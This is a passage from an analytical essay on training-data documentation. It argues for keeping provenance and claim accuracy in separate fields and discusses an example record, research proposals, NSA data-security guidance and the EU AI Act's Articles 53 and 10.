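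Readers don't always interpret the codes consistently either. Samet (1975) asked US army captains to compare pairs of coded reports and, separately, to assign a probability to each code. In about a third of cases, the two answers conflicted or didn't settle which report was more believable.

*A Dynamic Logic for Information Evaluation in Intelligence* (2024) proposes a formal procedure that makes credibility the main rating and then updates it using the source's reliability. That order makes it clearer what each piece of evidence contributed. For training data, a simpler precaution would be to hide the source's name from whoever checks the claim, and to require evidence other than the source's reputation.

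### One record with separate fields

A dataset could apply the same idea with five fields. The example below uses the French directive. The error and its correction are real, and the other details are invented.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Integrity | The digest matches the copy saved on 3 March 2026 |
| Origin | Official Journal of the European Union, French edition |
| Permission | The publisher allows reuse |
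| Source track record | In a random sample of 400 provisions, 4 later needed a correction that changed their meaning |
| Claim checks | Article 9(b), "at least one year": wrong. Evidence: the corrigendum, which says two years. A person checked this on 10 March 2026 |

The first four entries are favourable, so a single quality score would probably be high. A developer would learn that the passage is wrong only from the last entry.

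The claim check covers only one passage of the directive. Curators should mark every other claim "not checked" by default, so that nobody mistakes a missing result for approval. They should also record the date and the checker's identity, because a later correction or the discovery of a faulty checker could make the entry obsolete. The track record should come from a random sample of checked claims. If curators based it on the publisher's reputation, they would repeat the analysts' mistake.

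Gracia proposes a narrower step, adding a field to each document's record that points to any corrigendum, erratum or retraction notice. This would take little work because the EU, the editors of internet standards and Crossref already publish such information in structured form. But errors spread beyond the documents that first contained them. Gracia found at least 124 errors on web pages that had been corrected in EU law, and for 113 of them the confirmed page was outside the EU's own websites. Storing checks by claim would let a curator search for these copies too.

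### What researchers, security agencies and EU law ask for

Proposals for documenting training data mostly concern its history. In *Data Authenticity, Consent, & Provenance for AI are all broken*, Longpre, Mahari and colleagues (2024) call for a common standard that would help developers trace sources, verify consent and comply with licences. They want creators to tag their work, developers to publish structured records and regulators to set minimum requirements. They point out that collections built from hundreds of datasets often lose the original records, and that companies have an incentive to disclose little because disclosure can lead to lawsuits. They also suggest legal protection for organisations that share the information.

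Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that such standards don't address AI risks directly, but consider them a prerequisite for assessing those risks. A record of origin is most useful for accuracy after someone discovers an error, because it helps them find everything else from the same source.

Security agencies combine the questions of accuracy and origin more closely. Agencies from the US, Australia, New Zealand and the UK wrote NSA's *AI Data Security* (2025), whose first recommendation is headed "Source reliable data and track data provenance". It advises organisations to use accurate data, from authoritative sources where possible, and to log the data's path through their systems. A later passage lists fact-checking as a method of "provenance verification", although checking a fact doesn't show where a document came from.

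The same guidance is careful elsewhere, quoting a warning that Content Credentials alone can't show whether content is "true" and calling the filtering of inaccurate training data "a best-effort endeavor". Its advice for web-crawled data is less convincing. It suggests trusting an image and its caption only if the pair appears on many websites. This would stop an attacker who controls one site, but the Pravda network has about 150 sites.

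The shared heading has a practical justification. The guidance is for organisations that need a list of things to do when data arrives, and the same staff will probably deal with both problems. An attacker who plants false articles creates problems of both origin and accuracy, and staff can usually check origin the day the data arrives. A shared heading in a checklist therefore does little harm, but a shared database field is riskier because "verified" could mean either that a signature matched or that someone checked the claims.

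The EU's AI Act addresses provenance and accuracy in separate rules for different developers. Article 53 requires providers of general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots, to publish a summary of the content they used for training. A provider could describe its sources perfectly and still have trained on thousands of false pages. Article 10 requires the datasets for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, to be relevant, representative and "to the best extent possible, free of errors". An error in a table of job applicants might be a wrong date or a missing value, but it isn't obvious how this standard would apply to a web corpus full of disputed claims.

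Under the Act as adopted in 2024, Article 53 took effect on 2 August 2025, but models already on the market were given two more years to comply. Article 10 was due to apply to most high-risk systems from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing this to December 2027 at the latest. Developers should take the date from the latest consolidated text, because a 2024 web page can quote the original law correctly and still give a date that no longer applies.
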